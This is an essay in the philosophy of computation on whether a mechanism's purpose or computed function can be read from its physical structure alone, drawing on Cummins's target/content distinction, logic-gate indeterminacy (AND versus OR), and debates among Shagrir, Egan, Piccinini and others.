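# Can the purpose of a computational mechanism be read off its physical architecture alone?

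## What is the difference between what a mechanism computes and what its states are for?

A computational mechanism is a physical system that people describe as computing something, such as a logic circuit, a desktop computer running a program or a circuit of neurons. One question about such a system is what it computes, meaning which outputs it gives for which inputs. Another is what its internal states are for, meaning what job a given state has and what the state would have to be like for that job to go well. Philosophers of mind face the second question when they try to say what makes a brain state represent one thing and not another. Engineers face it in reverse engineering, when they examine an existing system to work out how it works and what its makers built it to do.

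The word "function" can refer either to what a mechanism computes or to what its states are for, which causes much confusion. In mathematics, a function is a rule that pairs each input with an output, as addition pairs 2 and 3 with 5. In everyday speech, a thing's function is its purpose, as when someone says that a smoke alarm's function is to warn of fire. "Architectural function" is not a standard term in the literature, but it is a convenient label for what a mechanism or one of its parts does because of how it is organised, including the mathematical function it computes. The label serves only to distinguish what a mechanism does from what the mechanism, or one of its states, is supposed to do.

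### Physical and functional architecture

"Architecture" is ambiguous too. In 1964 IBM announced System/360, a line of six computer models that ran the same programs, although the fastest was about fifty times as powerful as the slowest. In *Architecture of the IBM System/360*, Amdahl, Blaauw and Brooks (1964) used the word for the machine as a programmer sees it, expressly excluding data flow, logical design and physical construction, which differed a lot between models. The smallest machine moved data 8 bits at a time and kept its general registers (the small stores for numbers in current use) in main memory, while the largest moved 64 bits at a time and had separate transistor registers. Programmers could ignore these differences. Amdahl and colleagues remarked that the programmer and the engineer may each see registers and counters that do not exist for the other.

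IBM's "architecture" is close to what philosophers call functional architecture, the organisation of a mechanism described by the jobs of its parts. "This storage location holds the current chess position" is a statement about functional architecture. Physical architecture is the parts themselves, their physical properties and their connections, described without saying what any of them is for. Such a description can list every transistor, threshold voltage and wire, and a patient enough observer could work out from it how each physical state leads to the next.

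If we consider only a mechanism's physical architecture, we exclude four kinds of evidence that people normally use to work out its purpose. The first is variable names, since a programmer who calls a variable CURRENT_POSITION has told the reader what it is for. The second is manuals and labels, which are excluded for the same reason. The third is the mechanism's history, whether that is a designer's plan or a course of natural selection. The fourth is its surroundings, meaning whatever feeds its inputs and whoever acts on its outputs. This makes the question much narrower than the everyday one, in which a person who finds an odd tool in a kitchen drawer already has its location as a clue to its purpose.

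### The adding machine

Even the claim that a machine adds requires more than a list of its physical states. Robert Cummins explains why, using an ordinary adding machine, in *Interpretational Semantics*, a chapter of his book *Meaning and Mental Representation* (1989). Addition relates numbers, and numbers are not states of any physical object. The machine has button presses and displays. A user presses "clear", a first numeral, "plus", a second numeral and "equals", and the machine enters a display state. In Cummins's vocabulary, the machine *satisfies* this pairing of button sequences with displays, *g*, because the inputs and outputs of *g* are themselves events and states in the machine.

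To get from g to addition someone has to supply an interpretation, I, which assigns a pair of numbers to each button sequence and a number to each display. The machine *instantiates* addition if the interpretation makes the two functions match everywhere:

$$g(x) = y \quad \text{if and only if} \quad +(I(x)) = I(y)$$

When someone enters the sequence for 2 and 3, the machine turns the button presses into a display, and the interpretation I maps that display to a number. The same interpretation maps the button presses to the pair (2, 3), which addition maps to 5. If the displayed number matches the sum for every sequence, the machine adds. Cummins called this the Tower Bridge picture, with the physical function as the lower span, the mathematical function as the upper span and the interpretation as the two towers.

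The symbols printed on the buttons don't determine whether the machine adds. If the factory mislabelled the buttons and crossed the wires to the display, the machine would look broken, but a patient user could still find a mapping under which its displays track sums, and under that mapping it would add as well as before. Cummins also imagined the machine as an archaeological discovery. The finder knows from documents that it is an adding machine, but turning the handle produces one meaningless state after another until the finder discovers an interpretation under which the changes of state are sums. Without the documents, the finder would also have to guess which function to look for.

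If any matching counted as an interpretation, the machine would compute far too much. Suppose someone claims that it multiplies. After 2 and 2 the display shows "4", which the claimant reads as 4, the product. After 1 and 3 the display again shows "4", but the claimant must read it as 3. Keeping this up requires ignoring the display and doing the multiplication oneself. Cummins therefore asked for a "direct" interpretation, one in which the machine does the computing, but he admitted that he could not define directness. Requiring the two functions to have the same structure is not enough, because x + y has the same structure as 2π(x + y), yet nobody thinks that a simple adding machine computes the second. He assumed, reasonably but without proof, that a good account of directness exists, because the ordinary explanation of adding machines is plainly correct and depends on one.

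Now suppose that we grant him all of this, and that the machine adds. We still don't know what the sums are for. A shopkeeper may use it to total bills and a returning officer to total votes, and g is the same in both places. Frances Egan, in *How to Think about Mental Content*, gives a better case, from a theory by Shadmehr and Wise of how the brain moves a hand towards an object. One step of the theory subtracts the position of the hand from the position of the object, each as the eye locates it:

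$$X_t - X_{ee} = X_{dv}$$

Here $X_t$ is the position of the object, $X_{ee}$ is the position of the hand, and $X_{dv}$ is the displacement the hand has to make. Egan points out that a sailor who knows the distance and bearing from the home port to both the ship and a buried treasure could use the same subtraction for a completely different purpose, to find the course to the treasure.

### The chess machine

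The adding machine shows that states need an interpretation before they stand for numbers. A second example brings in purpose, because one of its states does stand for something but is still a mistake. *Representations, Targets, and Attitudes* (Cummins, 1996) describes a chess machine, Σ, in an endgame where it has a king, a bishop and a knight against a lone enemy king. Σ stores positions in a matrix, POS(row, column), in which each entry names the piece on a square or is 0 if the square is empty. In the current position, P1, POS(1,7) is the enemy king and POS(3,7) is Σ's own king.

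A subroutine called LOOK-AHEAD runs through a possible sequence of moves:

1. The enemy king goes into the corner.
2. Σ's king moves to the square that older chess notation calls KB5. The subroutine tries this move in order to prevent stalemate, the draw that results when the player to move has no legal move.
3. The enemy king comes out of the corner.

The sequence, M, leads to position P2, so the computation now requires a matrix that represents P2. Through some error, the program instead constructs R<sub>P3</sub>, which represents another position, P3, that happens to be a stalemate. LOOK-AHEAD therefore returns the result that M leads to stalemate, and the program rejects the king move for that reason, although the move does not have that consequence.

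Cummins defined error as a mismatch between a representation's *content* and its *target*. The content is what the representation in fact represents, here P3, and the target is what it is supposed to represent on that occasion of use, here P2.

Error is possible only if a representation's target can vary independently of its content. Σ lost a move because the program built R<sub>P3</sub>, which represents P3, when its target was P2. If content fixed the target, building R<sub>P3</sub> would have made P3 the target, and the matrix would have matched it perfectly. If the target fixed the content, any matrix built to represent P2 would have represented P2, whatever its entries. In either case there would have been no error.

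R<sub>P3</sub> accurately represents P3, so inspecting the matrix more closely would reveal no fault. If the pieces on the board stood in P3, the same matrix, stored as the current position, would be correct. Cummins makes the point again with a dog that Pavlov has trained to expect food at the sound of a bell. The bell produces a representation of food in the dog. That same representation is an error if the mechanism that produced it has the job of representing the sound the dog is now hearing, but not if the mechanism has the job of representing the expected stimulus. Cummins calls a mechanism with a job of this kind an *intender*, and he holds that a system's functional architecture fixes which intenders, and so which targets, it can have.

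Error is different from falsehood, and explaining it requires targets. P2 already suggests this, since it is a position that no one has reached, and a correct representation of it would not describe the current board. An examination gives a clearer example. A student learns that people recognise letters more easily in words than alone, which is true. Asked to choose the best description of the effect, the student gives this answer and loses the mark, because the effect extends to pronounceable non-words and another option includes them.

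Cummins's account of content is much less secure than the rest of his view. He held that a representation represents whatever it is isomorphic to, meaning whatever can be matched with it piece by piece so that the relations among the pieces are preserved. The philosopher Ruth Millikan, in *Review of Cummins Representations, Targets and Attitudes*, objected that this leaves content undetermined, because the matrix could represent any chess position under a suitable rule for reading it. We therefore cannot say that R<sub>P3</sub> missed its target until we know the rule, and for Millikan the right rule is the one that evolution or learning has designed the rest of the system to apply. The objection seems correct, at least against someone who has only the hardware to go on, since a bank of voltages does not come with a convention about rows and columns. It does not affect the distinction between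 target and content, which Millikan accepts and says she had already drawn in other words in 1984.

### Three questions about one state

Together, the two machines raise three questions that people often treat as one. An engineer with no documentation could open up Σ just after it has built R<sub>P3</sub>.

The first question is which physical states count as symbols. The voltages the engineer finds vary continuously, so he has to decide which ones to treat as the same. A *labelling* assigns symbols such as 0 and 1 to ranges of physical states. The second question is which function the machine computes over those symbols, for instance whether a routine turns a position and a list of moves into a new position. The third is what the resulting state is for. An engineer who had answered only the first two would know that the matrix represents P3, but not that this was a mistake. To know that,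 he would also have to know that this matrix, in this place, was supposed to represent the position after M.

Recent work on computation separates the first two questions. In *On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy*, Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir argue that philosophers have treated two distinct phenomena as a single problem about what a system computes. One is how physical states are grouped, and the other is how the groups are interpreted. In *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, Mace and Roskies describe a similar division in Egan's more recent work, where a "realization function" picks out the physical structures that do the representing and an "interpretation function" maps those structures to mathematics.

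The questions are separate, but it may not always be possible to answer them in order. Egan thinks that the mathematical description of a mechanism does not depend on the environment in which the mechanism normally works. Shagrir disagrees in *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, arguing that what the states are specifically about, such as the position of a hand, helps determine which mathematical function the system computes. If he is right, an engineer may have to settle part of the third question before finishing the second.

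### Determination and evidence

"Can you read the purpose off the structure?" can itself mean two things. It can mean that structure *determines* purpose, so that no two mechanisms with the same physical architecture could differ in what they are for. Or it can mean that structure is *evidence* of purpose, so that someone who learns the structure ought to think some purposes more likely than before. In terms of probability, a structure S favours purpose A over purpose B when

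$$P(S \mid A) > P(S \mid B)$$

that is, when one would expect to meet such a structure more often among things made for A than among things made for B.

One pair of physically identical mechanisms with different purposes is enough to refute the claim that structure determines purpose, but it barely weakens the claim that structure is evidence of purpose. Suppose that nine in ten machines with a certain wiring are for totaling bills and the tenth is for totaling votes. Structure then doesn't determine purpose, but anyone who guesses "bills" will be right nine times in ten. Conversely, structure might determine purpose in a way too complicated for any investigator to work out. The claim of determination would then be true, but it wouldn't help anyone identify a particular circuit's purpose.

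Philosophers have already drawn this contrast for the question of what a system computes. In *The indeterminacy of computation*, Fresco, Copeland and Wolf argue that, special cases aside, the dynamics of a physical system do not determine which function it computes. In *Computational indeterminacy and explanations in cognitive science*, Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir accept that the physical dynamics may fail to select a unique answer, but argue that scientists can still rationally single one out by the same means they use to confirm any other physical hypothesis. The two positions are compatible. Neither result automatically applies to purpose, since an investigator could establish which function a device computes and still not know whether it was meant for an arm or a ship.

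## Does physical structure settle which function is computed?

The philosophers Hilary Putnam, in 1988, and John Searle, in 1992, argued that almost any physical object carries out almost any program. If they were right, an engineer who opened an unlabelled circuit could learn nothing about which function it computes, because it would compute every function. In *Why we view the brain as a computer*, Shagrir (2006) reports that Putnam gave a proof that every physical system meeting certain minimal conditions implements every finite-state automaton, an abstract machine with a limited number of states and a rule for moving between them. Shagrir also reports Searle's claim that one can regard any physical process as executing any computer program.

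Piccinini (2007) reconstructs the reasoning in *Computing Mechanisms*. Suppose that a system computes whenever its physical states map onto the states of a computation, and that any mapping will do. Because properties such as temperature vary continuously, a physical object passes through uncountably many states, which is always enough to pair with the countably many steps of a program.

A stone warming in the sun can be matched to a program that passes through the states A, B, A and C. We call the stone's condition at nine o'clock A, its condition a minute later B, the next one A again and the one after that C. Being in state A then means being in either the first condition or the third. This is an odd sort of state, but the assumptions allow it, so the stone has run the program.

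Putnam and Searle both concluded that "the brain computes" has no empirical content. Piccinini argues that engineers and neuroscientists settle disputes about what a system computes by collecting facts about the system. If Putnam's and Searle's assumptions imply that such facts make no difference, then at least one of those assumptions is false. This seems to me the right method, though it doesn't yet identify which assumption is false.

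### Causes that would hold for other inputs

The problem is probably that the mapping is too unconstrained. The stone's states match only one run of the program, but a program also specifies what would have happened if the inputs had been different. David Chalmers and others therefore required the physical states to be causally connected in a way that would also hold in cases that never occur.

Rescorla, in *A Theory of Computational Implementation*, gives an exact version. He describes a computational model by a set of states $S$, a set of inputs $I$, a starting state and a transition function $\delta$. A physical system implements the model only if it can be in all of those states, can receive all of those inputs, normally begins in the starting state, and meets this condition for every state $s$ and input $i$:

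$$\text{if the system were in } s \text{ and received } i, \text{ it would pass to } \delta(s,i)$$

Rescorla's example is a lift that serves two floors. It has four states (either floor, with the door open or closed) and four buttons, which makes sixteen combinations of state and button. To implement the model, the lift must be built so that it would make the right move in all sixteen, including any that no passenger ever tries. The stone has no buttons and no disposition to respond to them, so it does not implement the model.

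Piccinini adds that a good account must allow for miscomputation, in which a machine computing a function produces $o_2$ for an input whose correct output is $o_1$. If any mapping is allowed, we can always relabel the wrong output as the right one, so no machine ever miscomputes. He also wants to exclude planetary systems, hurricanes and stomachs, which obey regular laws and would react in definite ways to other inputs. He therefore counts something as a computing mechanism only if computing is its function, in the sense that pumping is a function of the heart. On this view, we must know something about a device's purpose before we can say that it computes.

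The causal condition rules out the stone, but it does not guarantee a single answer. Rescorla notes that an accurate model need not be complete, and two different models can both be accurate. Shagrir (2012) argues in *Computation, Implementation, Cognition* that the replies to Putnam and Searle still allow for systems that, under the actual laws of nature, implement different complex automata at the same time. Chalmers accepts that some systems perform more than one computation and, as Papayannopoulos and colleagues report, doesn't find this alarming. He may be right for his purposes, since a claim about what the brain computes can be true and informative even if the brain also computes something else. But the claim that structure determines *the* function computed requires that there be only one.

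### One gate, two labels

Physical structure can leave it unclear which function even a single logic gate computes. Fresco and colleagues describe a gate with two input wires and one output wire. Each wire carries either a low voltage (0.2 to 0.7 volts) or a high one (1.0 to 1.5 volts), and the output is high only when both inputs are high. They credit the electronic engineer Ralph Slutz with a similar example from about 1950.

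Suppose that high stands for 1 and low for 0. The gate then computes AND, whose value is 1 only if both inputs are 1:

| Voltages in | Voltage out | Input 1 | Input 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| low, high | low | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| high, low | low | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| high, high | high | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Now suppose that high stands for 0 and low for 1. The same gate computes OR, whose value is 1 if at least one input is 1:

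| Voltages in | Voltage out | Input 1 | Input 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| low, high | low | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| high, low | low | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| high, high | high | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two columns are identical, so no measurement on the gate could favour one table over the other. The causal condition doesn't rule out either labelling, because the gate would respond correctly to every possible input under both. Most engineers would call it an AND gate, but only because they usually write 1 for the higher voltage.

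The structure still rules out most functions. There are sixteen functions from two binary inputs to one binary output, and consistent labellings of this gate yield only two of them, AND and OR. No such labelling yields exclusive or (XOR), which gives 1 when exactly one input is 1. XOR gives 1 in two of the four cases and 0 in the other two, whereas the gate gives one output in a single case and the other output in three, and renaming the voltages can't change that. An engineer could therefore learn from the hardware that the gate computes "AND or OR, depending on your convention". Fresco and colleagues consider stopping at such an answer but think it premature in neuroscience, where examining the neighbouring structures may narrow it further.

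Logicians call AND and OR *duals*. The dual of a function is what one gets by exchanging 0 and 1 throughout its table:

$$f^{d}(x_1,\ldots,x_n)=\neg f(\neg x_1,\ldots,\neg x_n)$$

Here $\neg$ means "not", which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. Some functions are self-dual, meaning they are their own duals, and for these the choice of labels makes no difference. The simplest example is NOT, because a gate that turns high into low and low into high computes NOT whichever voltage we call 1. Fresco and colleagues note that any circuit made entirely of self-dual parts also computes a self-dual function.

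One might hope that larger circuits escape the problem. For functions chosen at random the opposite is true, since the proportion of self-dual functions among all those with $n$ binary inputs is

$$\frac{2^{2^{n-1}}}{2^{2^{n}}}=2^{-2^{n-1}}$$

The share of possible functions that stay the same when the two symbols are exchanged throughout is one in four for two inputs and one in 65,536 for five. This calculation treats every possible function as equally likely, but neither engineers nor natural selection choose functions that way, so it doesn't show how common indeterminacy is among real circuits. Fresco and colleagues claim only that it shifts the burden of proof to anyone who thinks that size removes the indeterminacy. The number of rival functions does not grow with the circuit, because exchanging the symbols yields at most one other function.

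The rival may be much less natural than the original. Suppose a device has two gates that share the same two inputs. The first gives a high voltage when both inputs are high, and the second when exactly one is. With high as 1, these are AND and XOR, and if we read the two outputs together as a binary number, the device adds, so 1 and 1 give 10, which is binary for 2. With high as 0, the inputs 0 and 0 give 01, the inputs 0 and 1 give 10, and the inputs 1 and 1 give 11, which is the sum plus one in each case. The wiring is compatible with both functions. Anyone who found this device would guess addition, and would probably be right, but the guess relies on knowing that people often want to add and seldom want the sum plus one.

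Nor is the problem confined to two symbols. Imagine a box whose output voltage is the sum of its two input voltages, so that 1 volt and 2 volts give 3 volts. If each voltage $x$ stands for the number $x$, the box adds. If it stands for $2^x$, the same event turns 2 and 4 into 8, and the box multiplies:

$$2^{x}\times 2^{y}=2^{x+y}$$

Papayannopoulos and colleagues point out that people calculated this way for centuries with slide rules, which add lengths but carry logarithmic markings, so the user reads off a product. Fresco and colleagues argue that saying the box "really" adds because its voltages add up confuses the accumulation of voltages with the addition of numbers. I think they're right, although a person who found the box without a scale would reasonably try addition first.

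### Three voltage bands

So far the investigator has known which voltages to group together, but not how to label the groups. Oron Shagrir devised a case in which the grouping itself is undecided. In Fresco and colleagues' version, a gate responds differently to three voltage bands: low (1 to 3 volts), middle (3 to 5) and high (6 to 10). Its output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and middle otherwise.

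Suppose that we want only two symbols, with 0 for the lowest voltages and 1 for the highest. The middle band has to go with one or the other:

| Voltages in | Voltage out | Middle counts as 0 | Middle counts as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| low, middle | middle | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| low, high | middle | 0, 1 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| middle, low | middle | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
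| middle, middle | middle | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| middle, high | middle | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| high, low | middle | 1, 0 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| high, middle | middle | 1, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |

The gate computes AND if middle counts as 0 and OR if middle counts as 1. High is 1 and low is 0 in both columns, so the difference doesn't come from swapping the symbols.

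The gate's physical behaviour rules out only one of the three groupings. If we grouped low and high together as 1 and called middle 0, then low with low would require 1 and 1 to give 1, while low with high would require 1 and 1 to give 0. No function can give two different outputs for the same inputs.

Shagrir's original example includes a second gate whose ambiguity can't be explained by duality, as the three-band gate's ambiguity between AND and OR might be. The second gate's output is high if exactly one input is high, low if both are low, and middle otherwise. It computes XOR if middle counts as 0 and OR if middle counts as 1, and no exchange of symbols turns XOR into OR. When the two gates are placed side by side, the same hardware is an adder if middle counts as 0, because AND and XOR together add, but just a pair of OR gates if middle counts as 1.

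The three-band gate shows what Papayannopoulos and colleagues call *functional* indeterminacy, and the gate with two labels shows what they call *interpretative* indeterminacy. A system can have one without the other, and some have neither. They also suggest that the triviality argument is functional indeterminacy with every restriction removed, since the stone runs any program because we may group its conditions in any way we like. If there were likewise no limit on interpretative indeterminacy, symbols could stand for anything, and a very simple machine would count as solving problems that no computer can solve, because the person choosing the interpretation could build the answers into it.

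### Can we ignore the labels?

*Computational individualism* is the view that, given the laws of nature, two systems with the same physical structure must have the same computational structure. *Miscomputing Individualistically*, which defends this view, describes the opposing view as dominant. To defend individualism, one needs an account of computation on which the difference between the two truth tables doesn't matter.

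Dewhurst (2016), in *Individuation without representation*, accepts that we cannot tell from physical structure whether a gate computes AND or OR. He concludes that the computation itself is the physical pattern of inputs and outputs, and that AND and OR are further descriptions we add once we know what the voltages represent. For example, one gate's output is high only when both inputs are high, while its mirror image's output is low only when both inputs are low. Either could serve as an AND gate in some machine, but if both were in the same machine, we could easily tell them apart by their voltages. Dewhurst thinks this is enough to identify a computation. He treats the three-band gate the same way. It distinguishes three kinds of input, so any table with two symbols leaves out something it does.

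Fresco and colleagues object that if physical structure settles which function is computed, an electrical AND gate and a hydraulic one compute different functions, and so do two electrical AND gates that operate at different voltages. Dewhurst accepts that a three-band adder and a two-band adder are computationally different although both add, and he admits that his argument, taken to its extreme, might imply that no two machines ever perform the same computation. One way to avoid this conclusion would be to let experts decide which physical properties matter, so that voltage counts but temperature doesn't.

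That escape brings back part of the original difficulty. Fresco and colleagues cite Daniel Dennett's older point that the physical facts about a machine do not settle which changes are inputs and which are interference. A sudden warming, for example, could be either. The designer of an artefact decides which it is, but for a brain, Dennett wrote, there is "no Designer to interview, no blueprint to consult". An investigator who has only an artefact's physical architecture is in the same position, and so can identify Dewhurst's computation only after somebody has chosen the relevant properties.

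Coelho Mollo, in *Are There Teleological Functions to Compute?*, avoids the problem of the hydraulic gate by describing computation more abstractly. A computing system, he argues, follows rules that are sensitive only to the *degrees of freedom* of its parts, meaning the ways they can vary, whatever they are made of. A digital system needs at least two classes of state that it can settle into and that its rules distinguish. These can be voltage ranges or the presence and absence of beer tins in a certain place, so an electrical gate and a hydraulic gate can perform the same computation. Papayannopoulos and colleagues read him as taking the most basic pattern to be the computational one, which would make Shagrir's gate a three-state device and leave AND and OR to some other level of description.

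Coelho Mollo's account seems to me the best version of the view that structure fixes the computation, but it does not rely on structure alone. He holds that a system computes only if computing is one of its purposes, and he uses this condition to exclude the weather, which has no purpose even though we can model it on a computer. Two physically identical objects could therefore differ in whether they compute, if only one had that purpose.

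Several recent authors also leave the assignment of 0 and 1 out of the theory of computation. Shagrir, writing about a 2025 book by Frances Egan, cites Anderson and Piccinini's *The Physical Signature of Computation* (2024) and a forthcoming paper by Klein as examples. Leaving it out is reasonable, because two tables that differ only by an exchange of symbols have the same structure. Shagrir replies that leaving it out does not address the grouping of physical states. The pair of three-band gates supports his reply, because no exchange of symbols gives AND with XOR the same structure as OR with OR. He also objects that it would reduce Egan's "mathematical content", the numbers or truth-values that a theory assigns to a mechanism's states, to a mere gloss.

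### Can the rest of the mechanism decide?

Another approach is to keep AND and OR as different computations and look outside the gate for what distinguishes them. Piccinini concedes that Shagrir's device implements several computations. In his later work, as Papayannopoulos and colleagues describe it, which one counts depends on how the device interacts with its immediate surroundings, and this can be settled without appeal to what any state represents.

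This could work for the three-band gate. Suppose its input wires carry only low and high voltages, and its output goes to a motor that starts once the voltage passes 3 volts. Middle and high then have the same effect on the motor, so it makes sense to group them, and the gate is acting as OR. If the motor starts at 5.5 volts instead, middle has the same effect as low, and the gate is acting as AND. But if the motor has three speeds, one for each band, the connection gives us no reason to prefer either two-way grouping.

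Fresco and colleagues' main biological example is a neurone that helps locusts escape approaching objects. It combines one signal related to an object's angular size with another related to its angular velocity, and Fabrizio Gabbiani and his colleagues investigated whether it adds or multiplies them. Simple sums could not fit the firing rates they recorded. Their evidence suggested that the branches leading into the neurone compress the signals roughly logarithmically, the signals then add together, and the output end applies an approximate exponential. Adding logarithms and then taking the exponential amounts to multiplying, so the neurone as a whole multiplies.

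Considered alone, the place in the middle where the signals meet is like the box that both adds and multiplies. Fresco and colleagues say that the structures before and after it "tap off" multiplication, and that other neighbours might in principle tap off addition from the same place. More than twenty years of experiments reduced the uncertainty about the whole neurone, but on this view the middle part's computation is still indeterminate when considered alone.

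If the neighbours also compute, we must ask what makes their computations determinate too. Fresco and colleagues think that this regress sometimes stops, either because the neighbours do not compute or because the larger system has something like the self-duality of NOT. Otherwise, an investigator can establish only that the part computes $g$ if its surroundings compute $f$. Considering a larger circuit need not help, because if we exchange 0 and 1 on every wire at once, each gate becomes its dual and all the connections still fit.

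### Does content decide?

In *The Nature of Physical Computation*, Shagrir distinguishes *implementing* an automaton from *computing*. In Shagrir's view, a device may implement several automata, and which ones it implements is an objective matter, independent of meaning. Which of them it computes depends on what its states represent.

Surprisingly, this implies that some machines with definite rules do not compute. Shagrir considers a vending machine that accepts five-cent and ten-cent coins, tracks the total in its internal states, and releases a drink when it has received enough. It seems to follow a program without representing anything. He replies that it implements an automaton but computes nothing until somebody treats its states as representations, and that otherwise almost every physical process would be a computation. I don't find this very persuasive, because a condition about purpose,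 like the one Piccinini and Coelho Mollo use, could exclude stomachs and hurricanes but still count the vending machine. The case for representational content therefore depends mainly on whether we need it to determine if a device computes AND or OR.

In the discussion of Egan's book, Shagrir argues that the function a mechanism computes depends partly on what its physical states represent. His example is a robot arm with two pressure sensors, connected to the arm through a gate whose output is low only when both inputs are low. In one set-up, pressure on a sensor produces a high voltage, and the arm moves if either sensor is pressed. In the other, pressure produces a low voltage, and the arm moves only if both are pressed. We would explain the first movement by saying that the gate computes OR and the second by saying that it computes AND, although the gate is the same. Shagrir attributes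 the difference to the fact that high voltages represent pressure in the first set-up and low voltages represent it in the second.

Egan disagrees, arguing in *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir* that the difference between the set-ups is causal and can be explained without appeal to representation. She is surely right about the movement. If we know which voltage each sensor produces and which voltage moves the arm, we can predict everything the arm will do without asking what any voltage represents. She also says that once we have specified how the gate behaves under different input voltages, nothing about its computational description remains indeterminate. This is harder to accept, since the gate's response to each voltage is the same in both set-ups and fits both truth tables. The causal differences between the set-ups are in the sensors and the arm.

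Suppose, then, that we include the sensors and the arm in the physical architecture. In the first set-up, the arm moves if either sensor is pressed, which looks like OR. Equivalently, the arm stays still only if both sensors are unpressed, which looks like AND. We can call the device an OR mechanism only if we write 1 for pressure and movement, and 0 for their absence. That choice is natural if the arm is there to move when a sensor is pressed. The opposite choice is just as natural if the arm is there to hold still when neither is pressed, as a clamp might be, even though the wiring is the same.

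## Can the target of a state be read from the program that uses it?

A program provides more evidence of purpose than a gate or a robot arm does, because it contains routines that store states, fetch them later and act on them. The way a routine uses a state might show what the state is supposed to represent. Cummins makes the strongest case that it does. His chess machine, Σ, built a matrix that accurately represented one position when it was supposed to represent another, and he argues that the program's organisation determines which position the matrix was supposed to represent.

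### How a program gives a representation its target

Cummins's explanation relies on intenders, mechanisms whose function is to produce representations of a particular target. One of his examples is a simple visual system whose function is to represent the sizes, shapes and distances of nearby objects. The target of any representation the system constructs is the present layout of those objects. The system may contain simpler intenders, such as one for edges and another for corners.

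Variables in a chess program illustrate the same idea. Cummins writes that "we name variables after targets." Suppose one routine stores a matrix under the variable CURRENT_POSITION after every move, and other routines treat whatever they find there as the current position. The current position is therefore the target of any matrix stored under this variable, even if the matrix represents a different position.

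Σ could store R<sub>P3</sub> under CURRENT_POSITION or under POSITION_AFTER_M, where M is the sequence of moves it is considering. Cummins calls the use of a representation for a target an *application*. Storing the matrix under CURRENT_POSITION amounts to claiming that the current position is P3, and storing it under POSITION_AFTER_M amounts to claiming that the position after M is P3. Either claim could be true while the other is false.

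Two applications can also make the same claim and still have different targets. In another of Cummins's examples, an intender for the contents of a basket produces a representation of a cat, and an intender for the location of the cat produces a representation of the basket. Either way, the result is a belief that the cat is in the basket. If the basket actually holds a dog and the cat is on a chair, the first intender should have produced a representation of the dog, and the second a representation of the chair.

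Intenders can be nested. The program can't work out POSITION_AFTER_M until it has a value for M, so the mechanism that represents the sequence of moves is nested in the one that represents the resulting position. Nesting allows a few variables to have many targets. If each side had five legal moves at every turn, there would be 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 sequences of three moves, and the same variable would have to represent the outcome of whichever sequence M held. The program creates these targets as it runs, so nobody has to build a separate intender for each outcome.

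Cummins rejects the simpler view that the target is whatever the system needs to represent in order to succeed, because success depends on many other things. A chess program might misrepresent the consequences of a bad move, reject the move for that reason, and go on to win. If the target were whatever led to success, the faulty matrix would count as correct. *Structural Semantics* (Johnson 2002) quotes another of Cummins's examples, a field mouse that has to tell hawks from crows. Crows are much more common, so a quick system that often mistakes crows for hawks makes more errors than a slow and careful one, but it may keep the mouse alive longer.

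Cummins says that the target is what the system "expects" to find when it looks up a representation. He uses the word figuratively, to mean that the system's design incorporates an assumption about what each intender's representations will represent, just as a programmer writes the rest of a program on the assumption that CURRENT_POSITION will hold the current position. From this he concludes that a system's functional architecture fixes which targets are possible for it.

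He adds that although the architecture determines that Σ has an intender for the current position, the world determines what that position is. When someone moves a piece, the position that the matrix has to match changes, but the program stays the same. Someone reading the program could learn at most a description of the target, such as "the current position", and not which arrangement of pieces currently fits it.

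### Renaming the variable

Much of the appeal of this account comes from the variable name CURRENT_POSITION. If someone renames it X17, gives every other variable a similarly uninformative name, and deletes the comments, Σ will still play the same moves. A compiler, the program that translates source code into machine instructions, normally discards variable names.

Cummins can't object that the variable got its target from its name. If programmers name variables after their targets, something other than the name must determine the target. He also argues that a representation can't fix its own target by describing it. Someone who reads the sentence "The Eiffel Tower is my target" forms a representation with that content, but the representation's target is the meaning of the sentence, not the tower. The same argument would apply to a label stored beside the matrix, because the label would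 be another representation.

Some of the information in the variable's name can still be recovered from the code. In a typical chess program, one routine sets X17 to a fixed arrangement at the start of each game, and another changes it once after every move. The search routine copies X17 into X18 and tries out moves on the copy. A patient reader could work out from this that X17 holds a state that lasts from one turn to the next, while X18 holds one the program is only trying out. The reader can therefore still distinguish the current position from a hypothetical one after the variables are renamed. This is an important point in Cummins's favour, since Σ's mistake was to put the wrong matrix in the place for a hypothetical position.

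But the reader can't tell from the pattern what X17 is a state *of*, and can't always tell whether the program is handling X17 correctly. Suppose that, when a player castles, the updating routine moves the king two squares but leaves the rook where it was. Anyone who knows chess will call this a bug. Someone who has only the program will see a rule that lets a king jump two squares under certain conditions, and won't know whether it is a mistake in a chess program or a correct rule of some chess variant.

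Cummins's conclusion depends on the architecture being functional. A functional architecture already includes facts such as that this location is for the current position, so it is unsurprising that it fixes the possible targets. Whether the physical architecture, or the program with its names removed, fixes the functional architecture remains open. Answering this with Cummins's conclusion would assume what we were trying to show. Cummins could reasonably take the jobs of the parts for granted, because he was explaining how error is possible.

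Johnson brings out the difficulty with a program that she once wrote to average five grades. It adds each grade to a running total and counts the grades as it goes. The counter starts at 0, and the loop continues as long as the counter is less than or equal to 5, which makes it run six times. With the grades 67, 98, 87, 56 and 71, the total is 379, and the program stores this result under the variable Average:

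$$\frac{379}{6}\approx 63.2 \qquad\text{instead of}\qquad \frac{379}{5}=75.8$$

Johnson points out that the name "Average" doesn't determine the target, because it is only the programmer's reminder to herself. If the target had been the total divided by six, the program would have been correct.

She then asks what Cummins means by the "function" of a mechanism. If he means the mathematical function that the mechanism computes, we can find it in the program, but it is "add the grades and divide by six". That is also what Average in fact represents, so its target and its content are the same and there is no error. If he means the mechanism's purpose, the error is still there, but we can't learn the purpose from a formal description of the program. Johnson thinks Cummins means something close to purpose.

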